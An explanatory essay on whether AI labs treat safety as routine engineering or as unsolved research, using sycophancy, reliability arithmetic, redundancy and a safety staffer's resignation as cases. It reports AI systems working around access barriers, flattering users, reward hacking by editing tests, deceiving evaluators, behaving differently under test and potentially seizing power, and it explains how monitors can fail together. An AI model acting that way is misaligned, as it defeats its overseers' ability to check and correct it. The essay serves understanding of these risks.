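# AI Safety as Routine Engineering or as a Research Problem: How AI Labs Frame It and What Follows

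## What safety work in an AI lab covers, and the two ways of seeing it

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from harming people. The labs that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have staff, budgets and deadlines for this work. People describe it in two main ways. On the engineering view, safety is a property of the product, like speed or cost, and a lab achieves it by known methods of building, testing and fixing. On the research view, making advanced AI safe depends on scientific questions that nobody has answered yet, so a lab has to investigate them first.

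### The kinds of safety work

A lab trains a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of prompts with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the lab adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The lab then tests the model, has its own staff start using it, and eventually gives the public access.

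Labs do safety work at all of these points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of it. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a similar range.

Content safeguards limit what a model will say or do on subjects such as self-harm, violence and sex. Labs train some of them into the model after pre-training and add others as filters around the finished product. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits for users under 18. OpenAI also counted the harmless requests that the model refused, which matters because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

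Misuse prevention deals with people who try to get harmful help from a model. Their usual tool is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's training. Labs train models against jailbreaks, hire testers to invent new ones before release, and watch for them afterwards. In one test, OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

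Labs run most dangerous-capability evaluations between training and release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers, and the results determine how strong the other safeguards must be. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's rules then required safeguards even for use by its employees.

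Security protects the model from theft and unauthorised use. It has to start as soon as a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is worth stealing. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted who could access them.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Those situations cause most of the difficulty, because a lab can test only the ones it thinks of. Alignment work runs from choosing pre-training data to testing the model before release. After training Astra, OpenAI built a set of office tasks in which the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, while Astra did so in 19%. In a different test, with planted targets that a model could attack to cheat, Astra attacked none. OpenAI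 adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model rather than its answers. Researchers can do it at any point in the sequence, because they can examine any checkpoint they have access to.

### Why safety engineering is something else

Any of these kinds of work can fit either view. A lab can treat a jailbreak as a bug to patch, or as a sign that nobody knows how to make a neural network refuse reliably. Even testing, which looks the most routine, includes an unsolved problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

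The name of a third idea, safety engineering, can cause confusion. Safety engineering is the established discipline, from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, of finding hazards and showing that they are controlled. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that both call their subject "AI safety". One grew out of safety engineering, and its members set safety requirements for a system and gather evidence that the system meets them. The other formed around the consequences of AI smarter than humans, and its central problem is alignment.

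Safety engineering differs from the engineering view, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Safety engineers start before the system exists and continue until it is retired. They identify what could go wrong, assess and control each risk, set a level of risk they will accept, and document all of this. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that current work on AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) relies too heavily on test results, with the developer testing a finished model, finding nothing wrong and concluding that it is safe to release. A badly done safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

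A lab that checks a finished model against a list of targets and ships it when it passes holds the engineering view, but it isn't practising safety engineering. That discipline is much more demanding and can extend well into research. For example, Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider the risks of a new model architecture before building it.

### Five questions

To find out which view a lab acts on, it helps to look at decisions that cost it something:

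1. Who is responsible for safety, and can they stop a release?
2. What budget does the lab reserve for safety, in money and in compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models)?
3. What skills does it hire for?
4. What does it publish?
5. What ends the work?

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes, even when the user is wrong. It is a good test case because labs and academics have worked on it both as routine engineering and as a research problem.

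### A model that flatters its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score that the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

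The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for flattery, so it had only this vague complaint to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update.

A lab that treats flattery as a defect needs a way to measure it, a target score and a fix. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a near-ideal example. Anthropic used an automatic grader and found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the kinds of user pushback that tended to trigger flattery, created artificial training conversations based on them, and measured again. The next model flattered users about half as often in relationship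 conversations.

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including flattery. The agents repeatedly tried to improve scores on several benchmarks, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark they never saw. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which suggests that relying on one target number to manage flattery is risky. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they already had benchmarks, and distinguished them from alignment problems in which people cannot easily judge whether an answer is right.

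The other way to see flattery is as a sign that training rewards the wrong thing. The repair may then work while the cause remains, ready to produce some other failure that nobody has a benchmark for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out one such cause mathematically. Suppose that the model, before preference training, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and that a reward $r(x,y)$, learned from human ratings, scores each answer. An idealised form of the training produces a new model

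$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Take a prompt containing a false belief, and suppose that the original model agrees with it half the time. If raters slightly favour agreement, so that agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 and correcting answers 0, then agreement rises to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 2$. A small bias in the ratings has become a large one in the model. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the same pressure at $\beta = 1$ would take it to just under 3%, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

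This explanation fits OpenAI's thumbs-up story, but it is probably incomplete. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three flattery benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These are small models, and a commercial lab's training may differ, but the result shifts much of the blame from users' ratings to the example answers developers choose.

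*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed that preference training can pass on flattery from the models that wrote the sample answers, even when the data are neutral. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early finding of flattery straight after pre-training did not replicate on OpenAI's models. The cause of flattery remains unsettled, although labs can already measure it and halve it.

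If flattery is a defect, the team that ships the model is responsible for it and needs a test for it and the authority to delay the launch. If flattery is instead a symptom of how models are trained, someone has to be responsible for the training signals from one model to the next. In April 2025, OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

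Repairing a problem and tracing its cause need different kinds of budget. A repair can take little compute or money. Chen and colleagues allowed each method about half an hour of training on one chip, and each AI agent cost about $4 an hour. Tracing the cause means running tests on old checkpoints and analysing training data, which doesn't directly improve the next product. A product team under deadline will rarely do this work, so it happens only if the lab has set compute aside for it.

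This distinction affects whom a lab hires. It wants people who can write evaluations and build training data for the repair, but to find the cause it also needs some who can do the kind of mathematics above and some who can examine a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied flattery. They checked that strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the behaviour, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it.

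Under the engineering view, a lab should publish a score in the system card and give an honest account when something breaks, as OpenAI did. Research into causes requires publishing more, because other people have to be able to check it. Yang and colleagues could do their study only because the developers of their three models had released most of the training data and checkpoints from every stage. OpenAI has not released these for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot repeat the study on it.

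On the engineering view, a lab that had set out to halve flattery in relationship conversations could consider the work finished with Anthropic's result. Anthropic does not quite treat it as finished. It cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because so much else changes between models, and it leaves open what good guidance from an AI would be. On the research view, the work would end when someone could predict from a model's training how much it will flatter. The disagreement over training stages suggests that this is some way off.

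### Mixed views, and words without practice

A lab can treat some safety work as routine engineering and some as research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reused the previous model's biological safeguards, as an engineer would reuse a part that had worked. In the same document, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had left it less certain. Anthropic had some uncertainty about the biological risk too, so the difference is one of degree. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on each new model, including Astra, to check that earlier fixes still work, which is ordinary software practice. But it also found that Astra can control its own written reasoning better than its predecessor could, which makes the model harder to monitor, and OpenAI says it is still investigating this.

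A lab's wording also doesn't prove what the lab does. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery, but OpenAI didn't test for it before launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. Evidence that it keeps this promise would be a release that it delayed or changed because a model flattered people too much.

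## The argument that safety is engineering

In 2023 OpenAI announced that it wanted to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected on Twitter that this was the wrong kind of goal. He wrote that nobody ever "solved" safety for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. He argued that engineers make things reliable by refining them continuously, and he expected the same of AI.

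Airlines trust jet engines without a proof that they are safe, because generations of engineers found out how the parts wear and crack, and changed the design or the inspection schedule each time. If AI is like this, a lab that waits for a theoretical breakthrough is wasting time it could use to build, measure and fix. The work would also never end, so LeCun's argument doesn't support a lab that stops thinking about safety once a model passes its tests.

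His argument requires that what engineers learn from one version applies to the next, and that they can still fix a failure after it happens. Both have been true of jet engines, and most of the dispute is about whether they will be true of AI.

### How safe flying is, and how long that took

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became the company's chief futurist, wrote in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. Achiam himself worries that AI could cause human extinction, but he called the wholesale rejection of those practices by people who share that worry one of the dumbest mistakes that smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both statements to argue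 with them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

Labs have done part of what Achiam wanted. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that much of the safety work on current systems consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models become more capable. OpenAI's Model Spec is one example. In the professions Achiam had in mind, engineers write a specification so that someone can check the product against it, but OpenAI had no test for the Model Spec's line on flattery when it updated GPT-4o.

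Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, puts numbers on the comparison with aviation. According to Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Engineers express such rates in "nines". If a system works properly in a share $p$ of cases, its number of nines is

$$k = -\log_{10}(1 - p)$$

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. For aviation, the failure rate $1 - p$ is 1/16,000,000, or $6.25 \times 10^{-8}$, which gives about 7.2 nines.

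Labs' published results on model behaviour can be far from this. In OpenAI's office tasks with barriers, workarounds fell from 64% of runs to 19%, an improvement from 0.2 nines to 0.7. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI designed the tasks to tempt the model and a workaround in an office task is much less serious than a plane crash, but an engineer would still consider a system with 0.7 nines an early prototype.

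Aviation also took decades to become this safe. Barak notes that deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres fell by roughly two orders of magnitude in 50 years, or one extra nine every 25 years. Another commenter on Byrnes's post, who has worked on large cloud-computing systems, reports that after about three nines, each further nine is far harder to achieve than the last. Engineers have to spend more money, leave out features they can't show to be correct, and make changes more slowly.

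Barak uses aviation partly to show where safety is harder for AI. First, AI developers have much less time. He compares going from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to human-level AI with going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Second, an airline can track one outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

Even the unit for measuring failure rates is unclear. Flights are easy to count, but a lab has to decide whether to count conversations, single actions or days of operation. If a model handled a billion requests a day and failed as rarely per request as planes crash per flight, it would still fail about 62 times a day. That rate would be excellent if the failures were rude answers, but intolerable if they were working recipes for a pathogen.

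Despite these difficulties, Barak largely sees AI safety as engineering. He expects the first human-level systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models, so methods that work now should teach labs something about those systems. He also doubts that a single brilliant idea will solve the problem. He compares AI safety with computer security, which relies on many imperfect defences and on infrastructure built in advance. Finding software flaws faster, for example, helps little without an existing way to send trustworthy patches to people's devices. Adoption is also slow. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, an algorithm for checking that data have not changed, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

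But Barak doesn't think the methods are all known. He wants a lab to be able to make a model follow its specification with any number of nines of reliability, by putting in more resources where the stakes are higher, and he says nobody can do this today. He calls it a research effort, so one of the better-argued cases for treating safety as engineering has an open research problem at its center.

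### Hazard analysis

Achiam's phrase "best practices" covers a lot. Three of the most important practices in safety engineering are hazard analysis, redundancy and independent assurance.

Hazard analysis is a way of finding out how a system could cause harm before it does. Take an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. An analysis might go like this:

1. The engineers list the outcomes that nobody will accept, such as the permanent loss of customers' data.
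2. They look for states of the system in which that outcome becomes possible. One is that the agent has permission to delete the live database while no recent backup exists.
3. They trace the ways into that state. The backup program may have crashed, an employee may have granted too many permissions, or two parts may each work as designed and combine badly.
4. They estimate how likely and how severe each path is, and decide which to deal with first.
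5. They choose a control for each path. Taking away the agent's permission to delete is better than telling it to be careful, because the first control works even if the agent misreads its instructions.
6. They test the controls, and reopen the analysis whenever the system changes or something nearly goes wrong.

This requires less than Achiam's specification does, because the engineers only have to describe the outcomes they won't accept and the states that make those outcomes possible, not everything the agent should do. Another commenter on Byrnes's post recommends such methods for AI, in particular those of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents as failures of control. The commenter's example is a device that must not get hit by lightning. The engineers can't control the lightning, so they treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as the state to prevent.

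The second step is the weak point, because a team can list only the dangerous states it can imagine, and a capable agent may find others.

### Redundancy, and how it fails

Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Suppose that a lab uses three to stop dangerous requests: the model's own training to refuse, a filter on what users type and a monitor that reads the answers. Each misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chance that all three miss is

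$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Three mediocre safeguards with two nines each have produced a system with six. This is why redundancy is so attractive for AI, where nobody knows how to build a single safeguard that good.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three once in 1,000 cases. The filter and the monitor might be copies of the same model that they protect, so a disguise that fools one fools them all. The total becomes

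$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. The shared cause has made the system a thousand times worse, and it now accounts for nearly all of the failures. Adding more safeguards of the same sort does almost nothing:

| Safeguards, each missing 1 case in 100 | Dangerous requests that get through | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
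| Three, with a shared cause | about 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Four, with the same shared cause | about 1 in 1,000 | 3 |

If safeguards share a cause of failure, a lab that tests each one separately and multiplies the failure rates might believe that they are 99.9999% reliable together when they are only 99.9% reliable. To find the shared cause, the lab has to attack all the safeguards at once. To make shared failures less likely, it has to make the safeguards different from each other, for instance by building the monitor from another company's model or adding a control that doesn't involve a model.

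Attackers make the problem harder than it is with engine parts, because they search for the one case in 100 that the inspector misses. Barak recommends putting more weight on detection for this reason. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If a monitor flags only 10% of such requests, the chance that it flags that person at least once is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or over 99.99%. So detection can be more useful than refusal even when it is much less reliable on each request. But detection helps only if someone acts on the alert in time, and real attempts are never fully independent, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

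### Independent assurance

People who build a system are badly placed to judge its safety. They have a launch date to meet, and they won't test for a hazard they never thought of while designing. That oversight is another shared cause of failure, since it affects both the design and the tests. Independent assurance gives the judgement to someone else, such as the government regulators who must certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

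The builder first states what the system will do, under what conditions, and what evidence supports this. An assessor with no stake in the launch then checks whether the code meets the specification (verification) and whether the specification meets people's real needs (validation), a distinction Byrnes draws in his account of software engineering. A model could meet its whole specification and still fail validation because part of the specification was wrong. The assessor has to see the raw results, run tests that the builder didn't, and have the power to withhold approval rather than only give advice.

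Byrnes says that tests at the engineering firm where he worked gave more than a pass or fail. They also produced large amounts of data, which the engineers compared with their predictions. For example, a bracket might survive a vibration test but shake at a different frequency from the one its designers calculated. It would pass, but a careful engineer would still see the result as bad news, because the designers have misunderstood something about the bracket and don't know what else follows from the mistake.

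AI labs rarely have predictions of that kind. They can measure how often a model misbehaves, but they can't calculate that rate in advance from the model's design.

### Byrnes's reply to Achiam

Byrnes spent about six years as a physicist at that firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't call himself an expert in this sort of engineering, but his account of it is specific, and he uses it to answer Achiam, first with a no and then with a yes.

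In high-reliability engineering, as he describes it, a team knows exactly what a system is supposed to do and in what conditions. The team understands the system well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when some of them break. It checks those calculations with simulations and laboratory tests, then runs realistic tests at full scale. It keeps careful records to make sure nobody skips a step.

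He then tries to apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. His example is an AGI told to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. The designer of a sensor can specify that it must report a quantity every so many milliseconds with no more than a certain amount of noise. Nobody could have written such a specification for Bezos in 1994, when the cloud-computing business that Amazon later built didn't exist even as an idea. An AGI of this kind would be valuable because it does things nobody specified. So Byrnes thinks Achiam's hundreds of pages can't work, and that the safety researchers who have started writing such specifications are wasting their time.

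Byrnes argues that it isn't enough for the specification to list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system trying to get something done will find the loopholes in any list it follows to the letter. If it follows the spirit of the list instead, the length doesn't matter, and "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. In both cases, nobody knows how to build a system that reliably complies.

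Barak reasonably answers part of this by comparing the specification to laws and regulations, which run to hundreds of thousands of pages and which societies find useful even though courts also have to interpret their spirit. A detailed text settles the clear cases and leaves fewer to judgement. This is a good argument for writing the specification, but it doesn't show that a model will follow it.

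Byrnes's yes is more surprising. The Parker probe's sensors had to work the first time they entered the sun's atmosphere, and they did, although no laboratory could reproduce the conditions. He thinks AGI will present the same problem. Labs can run safe tests beforehand, but at some point AI systems will have a real opportunity to take power permanently, and they have to behave well on that first occasion. High-reliability engineering is the only approach he knows of that gives a team any chance of getting something right the first time, so he wants it used for AGI, though he says he doesn't know how to apply it. He blames OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks have neither the culture nor the time for such work.

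Simple statistics support his point about the need for understanding. After $n$ tests with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing aviation's failure rate this way would take about 48 million tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Engineers of very reliable systems therefore need a theory of the system as well as tests that can confirm it.

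Byrnes and Barak disagree most directly about whether safety requires deep understanding. Barak argues that people already manage companies and large software systems without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications and contracts. He suspects that the inner workings of AI models are too messy for an explanation that is both readable and right 99.999% of the time. Byrnes thinks that nobody can predict what a system will do in untested conditions without understanding it deeply. Companies fail and software crashes quite often, but societies cope because the damage is usually limited. Barak's examples therefore show that people can manage without full understanding when failures are survivable, which is LeCun's second condition.

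A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that labs aim for a smaller goal, 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks such as resisting certain kinds of hacking, just as car makers work on the car and leave traffic policy to others. Byrnes answered that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track, where it may be 99.99% reliable yet useless at high speed in cold rain. He calls working well in the expected conditions reliability, and working well in harsher ones robustness. He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust, since nobody has yet built one that can't be jailbroken.

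Another participant in the discussion argued that a lab won't have to trust a single AGI, because it will run a data centre of them, and if 99.9% behave well they can monitor the rest, much as reliable institutions are made up of unreliable people. This is redundancy again, and the arithmetic above applies. Copies of one model share the same training and weaknesses, while people in an institution differ much more from each other, so whatever misleads one copy may mislead many at once.

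### Failures that labs can already measure

So far the case for engineering rests on analogies. The best direct evidence is an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in which AI agents at Anthropic repeatedly revised training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

This is LeCun's continuous refinement, but much faster. Once a lab can measure a failure well, reducing it becomes a search problem, which the lab can automate and pay for by the hour. The speed also weakens one of Barak's worries. Aviation needed decades partly because each round of learning took years, while these agents finish a round in less than an hour.

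The study supports the engineering view for failures that already have benchmarks, but somebody first had to notice each of those failures and work out how to measure it. Experiments on small models also can't show whether the methods would work on a system that can recognise a test. If repairs are easy, the harder work is finding failures that have no benchmark yet, and most of a lab's effort should go into that.

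### Iterative deployment

One way to find them is to release the system. OpenAI releases systems in steps and uses the problems found in use to improve the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It explained why in a 2025 post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a sudden event that a lab could only practise for, so it withheld GPT-2, a system far weaker than today's, for fear of malicious use. It now expects continuous progress, with AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

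OpenAI gives three benefits: the lab learns about misuse it wouldn't have predicted, society gets time to adapt, and people get to use the technology. The first is hard to dispute, because no test team can try as many different things as millions of people will. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and only a public failure exposed it, but the company then used what it learned to change its testing.

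Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the same post when it came out. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that the post inclines it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. If a lab releases models by default, the burden of proof falls instead on the people who suspect a danger, and they usually have less information and time than they need. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were in that position, and OpenAI released the model despite their concerns.

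Byrnes objects to the assumption about small steps. Suppose someone fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would set the atmosphere on fire. It doesn't help to test one a tenth as big, then one two-tenths as big, and so on, because each test goes well until the last one. Gradual progress makes iteration safe only if the small failures come first and resemble the large ones.

### Robinson's resignation

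In October 2026 this criticism came from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its safety framework, the policy that sets which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (quoted in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

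Robinson grants that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises his objection, which is that the method guarantees occasional failures and that their stakes grow with the technology. For example, if each release has a 5% chance of a serious failure that no test catches, the chance of at least one such failure passes 50% by the fourteenth release. A lab can accept those odds when the failure is a chatbot that flatters people, because it can withdraw the bad version. Withdrawing a model would not undo the harm done by the autonomous agents Robinson asks readers to imagine, which behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals' computers.

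Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations and aviation, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single human mistake can't become a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. If that is typical of the company, it has made little effort to do what Achiam asked for in 2021.

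Robinson is therefore attacking iterative deployment on engineering grounds, which puts him on neither side of the usual debate. He and LeCun both appeal to aircraft, but LeCun means the decades of refinement that made them safe, while Robinson means the discipline that an airline or a reactor operator has to maintain today. Robinson also doesn't think that practices borrowed from other industries will be enough. He warns that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he also wants a new science for keeping dangerous autonomous systems under control.

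OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson also cited tighter security in its research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring of its models. This reply has some merit. In the week of Robinson's essay, as Constantin notes, OpenAI shelved a launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so it does not treat every problem as something to patch later.

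But the reply doesn't answer Robinson's main point. To keep models below the level it can manage, OpenAI has to know where that level is, and it finds out partly by trial and error. Outside testers and live monitoring are useful controls that can belong to a proper safety programme, but having them doesn't show that the people running the programme know how to design one. Robinson's account is one person's view, though his job put him in a good position to see how OpenAI prepared its launches.

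### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Robinson's view that the expertise exists elsewhere fits an increasingly popular definition of AI safety as safety engineering applied to a new kind of machine. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to this definition and defend a broader one, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes safety engineering for AI, but also research on biased algorithms, misinformation, breaches of privacy and the concentration of power in private hands, which AI safety researchers often treat as marginal or as somebody else's field.

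How a field is defined influences who works with whom, what gets funding and which experts politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that judging each effort by how much harm it could prevent would reduce harm more effectively than sorting efforts by discipline. They want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophic risks.

An engineering frame could leave out some harms, because engineers usually look for ways a system might fail, and some AI systems do harm when they work perfectly. For example, a government that uses AI to identify everyone at a protest would welcome 99.99999% reliability.

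The objection applies to the first step of hazard analysis, where someone lists the unacceptable outcomes, and not to redundancy or independent assurance as methods. The method allows a team to include mass surveillance or discrimination on that list. But if only the lab's engineers write it, they will probably list leaks, break-ins and rogue agents, and the lab will then control those hazards carefully but may overlook the others.

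## The argument that safety is an unsolved research problem

A team that lists the outcomes it won't accept from an AI system has made a start, and people who hold the research view want labs to do this too. But they doubt that anyone can make the list complete, or find out whether a system will keep to it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify what "safe" means for a general-purpose system.
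2. A capable system may behave differently when people are testing it.
3. Good behaviour may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover.
4. The tools for checking a system may weaken as the system improves.

Each of these problems has a reasonable engineering answer on its own, but each answer relies on something that another of the problems puts in doubt. A gap in the specification does little harm if tests expose it, and imperfect tests are tolerable if someone can watch the system in use.

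### Specifying "safe"

No one can say in one sentence what would count as success in building a safe general-purpose AI. The first people who tried to build an aeroplane could say that they needed a heavier-than-air machine to stay off the ground for a few minutes, and anyone could see whether it did. People can reject many unsafe AI systems, but if someone told them a finished system was safe, they wouldn't know what to check before agreeing.

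Cars are fairly safe even though nobody has a complete specification of a safe car. An incomplete specification is a bigger problem for an AI system because training, unlike building a car, is a search process that can turn up the gaps. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out different behaviours, and training strengthens whichever ones earn reward. If the model can earn the reward without doing the job, for example by editing the tests that its code has to pass, training strengthens that too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

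It gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose that a model cheats in a share $c$ of its attempts and honestly solves the task in a share $h$, and that the grader can't tell the two apart. The share of rewarded attempts that are cheats is then

$$\frac{c}{c+h}$$

Suppose the model cheats once in 1,000 attempts. On a task it honestly solves one time in ten, about 1% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training mostly teaches honest work. On a task it honestly solves one time in 10,000, about 91% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, even though the model's original tendency to cheat is the same. Labs want models that can do the harder tasks.

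Scientists who set research agendas treat specification as an open problem. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, checking that the system works as specified, and assessing the risk of losing control of it. Byrnes describes the first two as ordinary parts of software engineering.

### Why a good test result can mislead

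Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, that he wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. He says that crash tests give a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. People then drive the cars on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. If something still goes wrong, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI safety research may not work this way.

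Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while his rivals failed drug tests, until investigators found that he had run a very sophisticated doping programme. Now suppose that a lab changes its training and catches its model deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest. It may instead have become better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. If the model deceives in a share $d$ of cases and the lab notices a share $q$ of those, the lab observes

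$$m = d \times q$$

and can't tell from $m$ alone which factor has changed. A fall from 10% to 5% could mean that deception dropped from 20% to 10% while the lab kept noticing half of it. It could also mean that the model deceives as much as before and the lab now notices only a quarter.

This ambiguity doesn't affect tests like OpenAI's office tasks with barriers, where the graders could examine what the model did. For those tests, Karnofsky's King Lear problem matters more. Lear divides his kingdom according to how his daughters behave while he still has power over them. After he gives it away, he discovers what two of them think of him. A lab similarly observes its models while it can still modify them or shut them down, but it wants to know what they would do if they could prevent that.

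Karnofsky compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. A lab can't safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take power from people, and it may not understand the system well enough to find the equivalent of the device.

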